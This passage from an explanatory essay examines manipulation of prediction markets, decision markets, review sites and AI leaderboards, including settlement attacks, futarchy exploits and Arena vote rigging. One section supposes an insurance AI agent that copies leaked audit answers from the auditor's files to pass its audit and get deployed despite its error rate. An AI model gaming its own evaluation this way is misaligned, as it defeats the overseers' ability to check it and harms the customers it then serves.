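### How other traders respond to a push

Dai, Jia and Yu also built a model in which the market makers know how often manipulators buy contracts, but not which buyers are manipulators. After someone bets on a rise, one Bitcoin order arrives, either from an informed trader or from one who trades at random. If the bettor is a manipulator, they buy Bitcoin just before settlement when that order is a sale, but do nothing when it is a purchase, because the contract will probably pay anyway.

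The Bitcoin market maker suspects that a late purchase may be an attempt to push the price up, so it raises the price less than usual. This makes manipulation less effective, but it also means that late purchases by people with information move the price less. An ordinary trader who bet on a rise therefore loses some bets that a late purchase would otherwise have won for them. In the paper's numerical example, manipulators make only about 4 percent of the contract purchases, but an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents for a contract worth 47.

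In this model, manipulation makes the price of Bitcoin less informative, whereas Hanson and Oprea found that a manipulator could improve accuracy. The results differ partly because this model fixes the chance that a Bitcoin order comes from an informed trader, so the manipulator's trading can't encourage anyone to do more research. The manipulator also takes the place of the last ordinary trader, who might have been informed.

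### Settling on an average

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on an early version of the study, Polymarket announced a new settlement rule. For a week, the five-minute contract's start and end prices were each an average over the preceding 30 seconds. From 14 August, each average covered 60 seconds.

If a push raises the price by *d* for the last ten seconds, the 60-second average rises by

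(50 × 0 + 10 × *d*)/60 = *d*/6

Suppose Bitcoin stays $10 below its starting price throughout the last minute. A push of just over $10 at the end would win the bet under the old rule, but the new rule would require a push of more than $60. If each Bitcoin purchase raises the price by the same amount, the manipulator has to buy six times as much and loses six times as much on each unit, so the push costs 36 times as much. The manipulator could instead hold the price up by $10 for the whole minute, but that would give other traders time to sell.

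Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days after it. Relative to 2025, the rise in final order flow shrank from 30 percent to 13, and the final price changes were no larger than they had been in 2025. Some periods still had bursts as large as before relative to their other trading. When one of these went against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more, the favourite lost 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent in normal periods. (They measured the favourite's price a minute before the end in this comparison, because the average starts to form then.)

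The profits also nearly disappeared. Using the earlier test, Dai, Jia and Yu identified 921 accounts that had gained $7.4 million in manipulated periods before the change. Afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000 in such periods. Accounts chosen for their past profits would probably have done worse anyway, and the publicity may have scared some manipulators away. The change in outcomes is better evidence that the new rule worked, because it doesn't depend on choosing accounts.

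There was little sign that manipulators had switched to pushing the price throughout the last minute. Favourites lost more often in periods with large order flow over the whole minute, but about as much money changed hands in those periods as in others, so news may explain the upsets.

The evidence for longer contracts is less clear. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same single-price rule when it opened in October 2025. Final order flow rose by only about 7 percent, with no detectable effect on the size of price changes and no reversal. Dai, Jia and Yu argue that over a longer period the price usually moves too far from its starting point for a push to matter. But if Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, it moves only about 1.7 times as far in 15 minutes as in five, which makes close finishes about 40 percent rarer. That drop is too small to explain the difference. The 15-minute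 data also come from before the five-minute contract opened, when fewer traders may have thought of the scheme.

### When the traders can affect the event

Even when the event is not a price, the people who know most about it can often influence it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. Optimists bet on success, which gives them a reason to help the project, while pessimists bet against it and so have a reason to obstruct it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted.

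In their two-trader example, the efforts cancel exactly only if the market price is 50 cents. Effort in this model shifts the log-odds of success, ln(*π*/(1 − *π*)), where *π* is a trader's estimate of the probability. A small shift *m* changes that probability by about *π*(1 − *π*)*m*. Suppose the optimist thinks the chance of success is 40 percent and the pessimist thinks it is 10 percent. If *m* is 0.1, the optimist expects to make success 2.4 percentage points more likely, while the pessimist expects the same effort against the project to make success only 0.9 points less likely. The optimist therefore works harder, and the project becomes more likely to succeed.

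If both traders think success is likely, the pessimist's estimate is closer to 50 percent, so the pessimist works harder against the project and it becomes less likely to succeed. The market thus lowers the chance of success for a promising project and raises it for a doubtful one. The price reflects these effects and is still a sensible forecast, but the company has changed its project's chance of success by asking for a forecast.

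The model assumes that sabotage is no harder or riskier than help, which seems unrealistic when an employee can be fired for sabotage. It also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. Even so, a company that runs such a market should consider what its traders can do to the project as well as what they know about it.

When only a few people control the outcome, the price may contain no information about the question the market was meant to answer. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have private evidence about something, such as a candidate's quality. They trade in turn and then each vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average vote in dollars, and its price starts at 50 cents.

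Suppose the market maker uses the LMSR with *b* = 1,000, and Alice raises the price to 80 cents. Bob then earns $223 whether he raises the price to $1 and votes 1, as Alice will, or lowers it to 50 cents and votes 0. Alice stops at 80 cents because Bob would prefer to vote against her if she went higher. When both vote 1, she earns $470, and together they take $693, the most the sponsor can lose.

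The final price then matches the vote exactly, so the market would pass a test of its accuracy even though neither vote had to reflect the voter's evidence. Alice has a reason to use her evidence honestly only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. In one example with a different scoring rule, he has to refrain from trading more than 95 percent of the time.

### When token holders rule on the facts

Someone also has to decide what happened. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the result, and people with more tokens have more votes. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote*, anyone who proposes or disputes a result commonly posts a bond of about $750, and others have two hours to challenge a proposal. After two challenges, the question goes to the token holders, whose vote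 usually takes about two days.

In 2025 Polymarket users bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal proposed by Donald Trump. The market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had not reached an agreement. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames a large token holder. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports an allegation that one person used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25 percent of the votes. That isn't a majority, so if the allegation is true, many other voters must have taken the same side.

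The allegations are weaker for a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. Some users accused large token holders of manipulating the "no" ruling, but The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had ruled the same way on a similar outfit in May.

In December 2025, a $16 million market on whether the Trump administration would declassify files on UFOs that year resolved to "yes", although CryptoSlate reported that the administration had released no documents. Some traders had bought "yes" at 99 cents or more just before the ruling. The price had become a forecast of the vote that would settle the market. Paying 99 cents therefore made sense for anyone who expected a "yes" vote, whatever they thought about the files, while traders who bet on the facts alone lost.

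UMA responded to earlier complaints by letting only approved accounts propose results (The Block, *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). This prevents careless proposals, but anyone can still dispute a result, and token holders still decide disputes.

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of these votes. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarises it:

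- In most disputed markets, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.
- At least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result.

The analysis shows that some voters had a motive, but not how often they changed a ruling. With more than 1,150 disputes in 2026, even a small share of biased rulings would affect many traders. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation. Vague wording also causes disputes. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

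Polymarket could exclude voters who have bet on the result, but this is difficult when voters and traders can stay anonymous. Kalshi makes its own rulings (Chepkova 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*), so its traders know who is responsible but have to trust the company. Neither system lets traders correct a bad ruling by betting against it.

### An agent that can affect its own audit

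The insurance agent can get the price it wants without trading. Suppose it gets 3 percent of claims wrong. On an audit of 1,000 claims, it would make about 30 errors and have about a 97 percent chance of failing by exceeding the limit of 20. If it obtained the answers to half of the audit claims in advance, it would make about 15 errors, and its chance of failing would drop to about 8 percent.

An engineer who discovers the leak can profit by betting that the agent will pass, which lowers the price of the failure contract towards 8 cents. The engineer also has a reason to keep the leak secret until the audit is over. Because the price is below the company's threshold of 20 cents, the company deploys the agent, which still gets 30 claims in every thousand wrong. When the agent passes its audit in June, the market's forecast will look accurate.

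Averaging would help only if the agent could reach a small part of the evidence. Suppose the contract settled on the average of six audits. An agent with half the answers to one audit would average 27.5 errors and almost certainly fail, but with half the answers to all six it would average 15 and pass. The Bitcoin manipulators had to pay more to keep the price up for longer, but an agent with access to the auditor's files may be able to copy six sets of answers as easily as one. The auditor would do better to cut off that access and then write new claims.

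The company could also settle the contract on errors in real claims after deployment. The agent would then have to do the work well, or hide its mistakes from customers, to affect the result. But this would work only if the company deployed the agent, which is the decision it is using the price to make.

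## What if the price decides what is done?

Suppose an insurance company has to choose between two claims-handling systems, A and B, and opens a market for each. A contract in A's market pays $1 if the company chooses A and a later review finds that A handled real claims well. If the company chooses B, traders in A's market get their money back. The company promises to choose whichever system has the higher price.

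This arrangement is called a decision market. Hanson proposed it in 1999, and he calls government by such markets futarchy. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) uses the name "MAX rule" for the policy of always choosing the option with the best forecast.

### An attack that costs money only if it fails

Suppose A would have a 60 percent chance of doing well and B a 70 percent chance, and the market correctly prices them at 60 and 70 cents. An agent that wants the company to choose A can either raise A's price to 75 cents or lower B's to 55 cents. The table uses the LMSR cost formulas from earlier, with *b* = 1,000 in each market.

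| Push | Money committed | Expected loss if the company chooses A | Expected loss if it chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A from 60 to 75 cents | $470 | $54 | $0 |
| Lower B from 70 to 55 cents | $241 | $0 | $47 |

Raising A's price costs the agent money if it works, because the bets on A then settle. Lowering B's price costs it money only if the attempt fails, because if it succeeds the company rejects B and refunds the $241. The agent then loses only the use of that money until the refund. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, other people study the question because they expect to profit from the manipulator's losses. A successful attack on B leaves no losses for them to profit from.

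Traders who want to correct B's price also depend on one another. A trader with $60 can raise B from 55 cents to about 57.6, but the company still chooses A and refunds the bet. A second trader with $60 could then take B just past 60 cents, and both could expect a profit. Each has a reason to bet only if the other is likely to. They lose little by trying, because a failed correction is also refunded, but the agent can push again on the same terms, so whoever can commit the most money at the end decides the outcome.

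The more expensive attack on A is also a risk. In an ordinary market, a trader who brought A back from 75 cents to 60 could expect to earn $54. Here, the company switches to B as soon as A falls below 70 cents, and the trader earns nothing. A trader who cares only about profit therefore stops just above 70 cents, expects to earn about $31, and leaves A, the worse system, in the lead.

### Experts with no stake in the decision

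Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010. They showed that under the MAX rule, no way of scoring forecasts can always make honesty the best policy for traders, even if they don't care which option wins. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager will hire whichever of two developers has the better chance of finishing a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert knows the right figures are 70 and 80.

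If the expert honestly raises A to 70 cents, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also pushes B down to 69 cents, the manager hires A. With *b* = 1,000, the expert then expects to earn about $22 from correcting A's price, and gets back the $148 spent on misleading the manager about B. The project's chance of finishing on time falls from 80 percent to 70 percent.

The problem arises because traders are paid for improving a price, so the option whose price was most wrong offers the most profit, whether or not it is the best. Othman and Sandholm found that a single adviser is easier to deal with, because the decision maker can at least reward the adviser for naming the best option, for example with a bonus that depends on the project's success.

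Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result to any rule that sometimes gives an option no chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about B, and the company is certain to reject B. Nobody will observe how B would have done, so both experts would expect the same average payment for any given forecast. No payment scheme can then make each of them strictly prefer their own honest forecast to the other's.

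### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Their remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide each payment by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the company chooses the system with the higher price 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent of the time. If it chooses the less likely system, it multiplies all gains and losses in that system's market by 20. If it chooses the more likely one, it multiplies the gains and losses in that market by about 1.05.

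The agent that pushes B down to 55 cents now faces a 5 percent chance of losing 20 times as much, so its expected loss is $47 even when the attack works. A trader who restores B's price expects to earn the same $47 whichever system the company favours. The expert in the hiring example no longer gains by talking down developer B. The larger payments are necessary because, without them, a 5 percent chance that the company chooses B would bring the agent's expected loss to only about $2.40.

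Choosing the worse system one time in 20 lowers the average chance of success by half a percentage point in this example. It also raises the sponsor's average payment to traders, because they can now expect to earn money in both markets instead of only in the chosen system's. If both markets open at 50 cents and traders move them to the right prices, the average payment rises from $82 to $102. The sponsor's largest possible loss rises much more, from $693 to about $13,900, and choosing the less favoured system with a 1 percent chance would raise it to about $69,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) gives these large, unpredictable payments as a reason to look for another method.

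Traders also have to cover larger losses. Moving B's price back from 55 cents to 70 would normally put $405 of a trader's money at risk. With the multiplier, the trader could lose $8,100, which the exchange would have to collect in advance or trust the trader to pay.

Chen, Kash and colleagues show how a sponsor with a fixed budget can keep the random choice as rare as possible. The sponsor divides the most it might have to pay for an option, before any multiplier, by its budget, which gives the minimum chance that option must have of being chosen. If A opened at 50 cents and closed at 60, that payment would be $182, and with a budget of $10,000 A would need a chance of at least 1.8 percent.

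It is harder to make the manager's commitment to a random choice credible. Once the markets have closed, a manager who has drawn the slower developer has a strong incentive to hire the faster one anyway. If traders expect this, they again have an incentive to manipulate prices. Chen, Kash and colleagues call it "simply not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer, and think practical decision markets will probably need a more believable mechanism. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

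The remedy also assumes that traders gain nothing from the decision itself. An agent that wants to be chosen can still pay the $47 to raise A's chance from 5 percent to 95 percent, and it profits if being chosen is worth more than about $52 to it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) treats such outside interests as a separate problem in the design of payments.

### Honest prices that give bad advice

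A decision market can also mislead when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that a conditional price measures how success correlates with a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. For example, people with high vitamin D levels live longer partly because they tend to be richer and thinner, so a bet on their survival would overstate the vitamin's effect.

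Dynomight illustrates the problem with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that this is heads. A market for each coin pays $1 for heads, and the organiser will flip only the coin with the higher price. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close and an equal chance that everyone learns which way coin B lands.

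Before anyone knows, a trader who buys B thinks as follows. If the truth comes out first and B always lands tails, the organiser will flip A and refund the bet. The refund removes some of the cases in which B would have lost. If the organiser otherwise flips B, the fair price is

0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents

B therefore has the higher price, and if the markets close before the truth is known, the organiser flips the worse coin. That coin is only one percentage point less likely to land heads here, but the gap can be much larger. If B had only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, its price would still be 62 cents, and the organiser would flip it instead of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time.

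Bolton Bailey ran an experiment with a simpler version, in which the organiser revealed the truth about B a day before the close. Traders priced B far above A until then, but the prices were right by the end.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts these calculations and calls the problem decision selection bias. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. Hanson proposes avoiding that sequence. If the decision time is uncertain, the organiser can hold a separate market just before each possible time, with "wait" as a third option.

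In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that people who know what the decision maker knows should be allowed to trade, and that the organiser should measure prices over a short period announced in advance. Measuring prices over a short period conflicts with one of the main protections against manipulation because, as the Bitcoin contracts showed, a short-period price is cheaper to push than a long average.

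Hanson also suggests rejecting a random 5 percent of the proposals the market would accept. This is less harmful than adopting bad proposals at random, and it gives traders a better reason to estimate accurately what happens without the change. As Hanson acknowledges, it does not correct the price conditional on adoption. It also leaves out the larger payments that Chen, Kash and colleagues require to make attacking a rejected option expensive.

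### When a false price comes true

Decisions can also follow prices in an ordinary stock market. In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, Goldstein and Guembel (2008) model a firm whose managers watch its share price before deciding on a project. Suppose the project will add $20 a share to the firm's value if conditions are good and subtract $12 if they are bad. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, so the project is worth $4 a share on average, and the managers would go ahead if they learned nothing more.

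A speculator knows the truth 80 percent of the time. On each of two days, the speculator and a noise trader can each buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and sets the price. The managers also see the total, and they cancel the project if the selling makes bad news seem likely enough.

Now suppose the speculator has learned nothing, but sells a share short on the first day. This means selling a borrowed share that the speculator must later buy back.

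- If the noise trader doesn't buy that day, the selling is visible at once. The managers cancel the project, the part of the share price that reflects it drops to zero, and the speculator breaks even.
- If the noise trader does buy, the orders cancel out and the price is $6.67. This is more than $4 because the managers may still learn something useful on the second day. The speculator then sells again. Two times out of three this second sale leads the managers to cancel, and the share sold for $6.67 can be bought back with the project worth nothing.

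Over all cases, the speculator expects to make $1.78. Selling on the first day instead of waiting lowers the firm's expected value by $0.89 a share.

Someone who thinks the price is too low can't rely on being proved right, because once the managers cancel the project, its true value is zero and the low price is accurate. The manipulation doesn't work in reverse, because a speculator who buys without information may push the firm into a bad project, which lowers the value of the shares they just bought.

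Goldstein and Guembel expect this kind of manipulation when a project is only slightly attractive, its result is very uncertain, and managers expect traders to know something they don't. The managers are still right to follow the share price. In the example, the firm is worth $7.56 a share on average when they follow it and $4 when they ignore it, because the speculator is usually informed.

One possible defence is to make short selling more expensive. In the example, a speculator who really has bad news expects to make $5.33, three times as much as one who knows nothing, so a moderate cost might deter only the uninformed speculator. Goldstein and Guembel caution that such a cost could also change how informed traders behave. The firm could instead commit to going ahead with the project unless the selling is very heavy, but it would then carry out some bad projects.

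Honest investors who sell on bad news alert the firm's managers, who may then fix the problem. This helps the firm but reduces the sellers' profit, so some investors may not trade on bad news at all (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012, *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage*).

### Attempts to force a proposal through

The longest practical test of futarchy is MetaDAO, which began operating on the Solana blockchain in November 2023. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which software carries out the members' decisions and controls the money. Each proposal has two markets in the organisation's own token. Trades in the pass market take effect only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's average price is higher in the pass market by a large enough margin, which Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy* puts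 at 3 percent.

In early 2024 Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens from its treasury at less than the market price. According to Solana Compass's *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal passed, mainly by bidding up to twice the token's value in the pass market. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed.

MetaDAO's founder presents this as evidence that futarchy resists manipulation. But because the proposal failed, the software would have cancelled Hawkins's purchases in the pass market, so he committed the $250,000 but would not have lost it. The people who sold to him there would have earned nothing. They sold because they would have profited if the proposal had passed.

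In MetaDAO's *Proposal 8*, Hawkins later offered to pay $200 per token or the average price in the pass market, whichever was higher. Under this rule, a buyer who pushes up the price in the pass market also pays more for the tokens.

MetaDAO's traders have turned down other buyers too. In February 2024 they rejected an offer from the investment firm Pantera (Blockworks, *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*). In October 2025 they rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms at 30 to 40 percent below the market price (The Defiant, *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*). These cases show that traders can recognise a bad deal, but nobody is known to have spent money manipulating the prices.

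The most serious known attack targeted Umbra, a privacy project that uses MetaDAO's system and held about $1.57 million in its treasury. On 31 July 2026, someone proposed to transfer almost all of that money to their own account. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* describes how the attacker raised the pass price with many small purchases and then sold $103,600 of tokens in the fail market, which drove the price there down to 26 cents.

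This sale was equivalent to pushing down system B. If the proposal had passed, the software would have cancelled the sale. But a trader sold $86,000 in the pass market, and 67 more trades over eight minutes brought the pass price back below the fail price. The attacker soon stopped, and the pass price ended 17 percent lower than the fail price. Because the proposal failed, the fail market settled, and anyone who had bought the attacker's cheap tokens kept them.

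A month earlier, an attacker had bought about $4.4 million of tokens in another organisation, BonkDAO, won an ordinary token vote with low turnout, and taken an estimated $20 million. Blockworks Research argues that Umbra's market worked better because it paid people for their attention. That is plausible, but the Umbra attack was easy to resist. Everyone could see that the proposal would empty the treasury, and the attacker committed only about $135,000 to win more than ten times as much. A richer attacker with a less obvious proposal would be harder to resist.

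### Proposals designed to pass

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several such proposals. In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for work that the organisation doesn't need. The token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed. For the proposal to pass, the price in the pass market has to be 2 percent higher than the price in the fail market. The consultant offers to buy any number of tokens at $1.02 in the pass market, losing 4 cents on each one.

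If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the consultant loses $400,000 and still comes out $600,000 ahead. They would have to sell 25 million to wipe out the gain. Many holders may not sell, because they would have to give up their tokens if the proposal passed and may prefer to keep them despite a small loss. Short selling would let people without tokens sell too, but they would need enough money to bear the risk. If the proposal fails anyway, the consultant gets a refund.

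One reader replied that holders would sell far more readily than this, since an organisation that pays one such consultant will probably pay others. The reader expected to value one organisation's token 5 to 10 percent lower if the organisation accepted an application for an overpaid job, even though the direct cost was only 1 or 2 percent. The post's author questioned whether one bad decision really makes the next more likely. Who is right depends on how holders behave, and we can't tell from the Umbra attack because the loss was so large.

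A vague proposal can also deter traders who would otherwise correct the price. If they suspect that the proposer is hiding good news, selling becomes risky even when the proposal is probably bad. A proposer can deliberately create selection bias by arranging for an important detail to come out during trading.

In the post's most difficult case, the proposer wins without trading. A firm that keeps the token easy to trade asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if the proposal fails. Traders who believe the threat lower the fail price from $1 to 96.5 cents, so a pass price of 99 cents is enough to win. Both prices are accurate, so nobody can profit by correcting them. The organisation would do better to refuse all such threats, but its rule compares only the two prices. The post concludes that people have to screen proposals before trading begins,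 which would give those people the power to block good proposals and let their own bad ones through.

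## Do ratings and leaderboards correct themselves?

A trader can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but a guest earns nothing by countering a hotel's inflated rating. The guest also has only one vote, while the owner may have dozens because extra accounts are easy to open.

### The arithmetic of a false rating

Suppose a hotel has *n* honest ratings with an average of *m* stars, and someone adds *k* false ratings of *f* stars each. The average moves by

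*k*(*f* − *m*)/(*n* + *k*)

Ten false five-star ratings raise a hotel's 3.8-star average by 0.11 stars if it has 100 honest ratings, and by 0.6 stars if it has ten. Ten false one-star ratings would lower the average by 2.3 times as much in either case, because 3.8 is further from one than from five. It is therefore easier to lower a well-rated competitor's rating than to raise one's own by the same amount.

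Later honest ratings dilute the false ones, so the average partly recovers even if nobody notices the manipulation. But the recovery is slow. The hotel with 100 honest ratings needs another 130 to cut the error from 0.11 stars to 0.05, and the owner can prevent any recovery by adding one false rating for every ten new honest ones.

A site could report the median or a trimmed mean instead of the average. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, and a trimmed mean is the average after leaving out a share of the highest and lowest ratings. The table compares these measures for a hotel with 100 honest ratings (5 ones, 10 twos, 20 threes, 30 fours and 35 fives).

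| Statistic | Honest ratings only | With 10 false fives | With 31 false fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.80 | 3.91 | 4.08 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average without the top and bottom 10% | 3.94 | 4.07 | 4.28 |

The median doesn't move until there are 30 false fives, and one more takes it to 5. It also hides real differences, since many good and mediocre hotels would share a median of 4. The trimmed mean does slightly worse than the ordinary average here. Trimming helps when the false ratings are ones that honest people rarely give, but more than a third of this hotel's honest guests gave it five stars, so the false fives don't stand out.

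### Voters who follow the score

The formula assumes that honest raters pay no attention to earlier ratings. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013), using a news site similar to Reddit. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Some comments, chosen at random, received a fake upvote, and others a fake downvote.

Later users corrected the false negative votes but added to the false positive ones. The false positive votes made later users 32 percent more likely to vote positively and raised comments' final ratings by 25 percent on average.

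People do sometimes correct a false signal without being paid to, but here they corrected only false negative votes, and an owner promoting a hotel would use positive ones. Even that correction may not have been deliberate. False votes of both kinds led more people to vote, and people on this site tended to vote positively anyway, so some of the recovery from negative votes probably came from higher turnout.

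Comments on a news site are also unusually easy to influence, because there is no other measure of how good a comment is. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports experiments with a video-on-demand service and finds less evidence of herding than earlier studies had. It tentatively suggests that this is because customers could learn about the films elsewhere. Rasooly and Rozzi's results on Manifold fit this explanation, since prices seemed to recover faster when traders could look up a forecast on Metaculus.

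### Fake reviews of hotels and products

Researchers rarely know which reviews are fake, so *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, and people on a third website were offering to write hotel reviews for $5. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room by credit card, which also made the reviewer easier to identify.

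Mayzlin and her co-authors expected most fake reviews to come from independent hotels with small owners. They estimated that such a hotel had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next to one of these independents had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. If a hotel has 120 reviews, the average number, and the honest ones average 3.8 stars, seven fake five-star reviews raise its rating by 0.07 stars, and six fake one-star reviews lower it by 0.14. The estimates assume that the two sites' users don't differ in how much they like independent hotels.

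A hotel has a reason to push down the inflated average rating of the hotel next door. But it gains from lowering that average whether or not it is inflated, while a trader who corrects a market price gains only if the price was wrong.

Luca and Zervas (2016) found in *Fake It Till You Make It* that restaurants on the review site Yelp were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. A restaurant with few reviews also benefits most from each fake review.

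*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers paid customers for good reviews. Research assistants joined the groups and, over nine months, identified about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers there. After a seller began recruiting, the average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at its peak, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20.

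Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the rise in sales alone is not good evidence that fake reviews work. But in March 2020 Amazon deleted reviews in bulk, and sellers who had bought reviews during or just before the purge got little benefit from them. By comparing these sellers with the others, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent.

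Once Amazon sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the average of new ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply. This is a kind of self-correction, but the customers who corrected the rating bore the loss, because they had already bought a disappointing product. In a prediction market, whoever corrects the price profits from the manipulator's losses.

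Economists had disagreed about whether fake reviews mislead buyers. In a 2006 model by Dellarocas, the best sellers can be the ones who invest most in manipulation, and their manipulation then helps buyers find good products. Similarly, a manipulator can make a price more accurate in Hanson and Oprea's model. In Mayzlin's 2006 model, sellers of worse products spend more on fake reviews, and the one-star reviews on Amazon support that prediction.

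These studies all predate language models that can write convincing reviews cheaply. Such models remove the cost of writing a fake review, but on a site with Expedia's rule, someone still has to pay for a hotel room. They should also make it harder to detect fakes from their wording, which was already unreliable. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a program that learned that fake reviews contained less detail about a hotel's layout, but its examples came from hired writers who had never visited the hotels. A hotel employee wouldn't leave out those details, and an AI system that had read the hotel's website might not either.

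Some methods detect fake reviews without analyzing their wording. One of the Amazon researchers told Nautilus that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a fairly small group of people, so the same reviewers turn up on many of these sellers' products. A seller who could run thousands of AI-operated accounts would avoid this pattern, unless Amazon made accounts expensive to open and maintain.

### AI models ranked by public vote

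The best-known public leaderboard for AI models has much in common with a review site. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the scale Arena uses,

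chance that the higher-scoring model wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52 percent.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Only about 1 percent of comparisons involve any particular model, so voting only when a favourite model appears raises its rank slowly. But the site calculates all the scores together, so votes on comparisons between other models can also change the favourite's rank. In the test, adding hundreds of false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones was enough to move a model up.

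That is less than a tenth of a percent of the votes. So few votes can matter because many models have nearly the same score, and a tiny change can move a model several places. The tests used past votes instead of the live site, where the operator might have noticed the attack. The researchers tried several defences but still considered vote rigging a problem that needed more work.

### Publishing the best of many tries

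Companies can also raise a model's score without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena, then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

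If a company tests 20 equally good versions and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The error is 1.1 points with two versions and 4.5 with 50, so the first few extra versions add the most error.

Arena scores are noisier than this. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap was within the margin of error, which was about 21 points either way for each score. But a company that publishes only its best result exploits this error. If these are 95 percent margins, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 22.

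Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible if each version gets more votes than those two copies did. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, but give two different figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objects that these gains depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. The objection is fair because even a 50-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than twice the noise in the experiment with identical copies.

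Arena also argues that testing helps companies find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. This defence is reasonable when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model. Both versions had done well in Cohere's internal tests, and they scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena. But the version that Arena's voters prefer may not be the best for other purposes.

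In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the version a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that this doesn't answer the objection, because a company can release whichever version scored highest and keep the other scores secret. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently. Readers could then see that a model was the best of 27 and discount its score.

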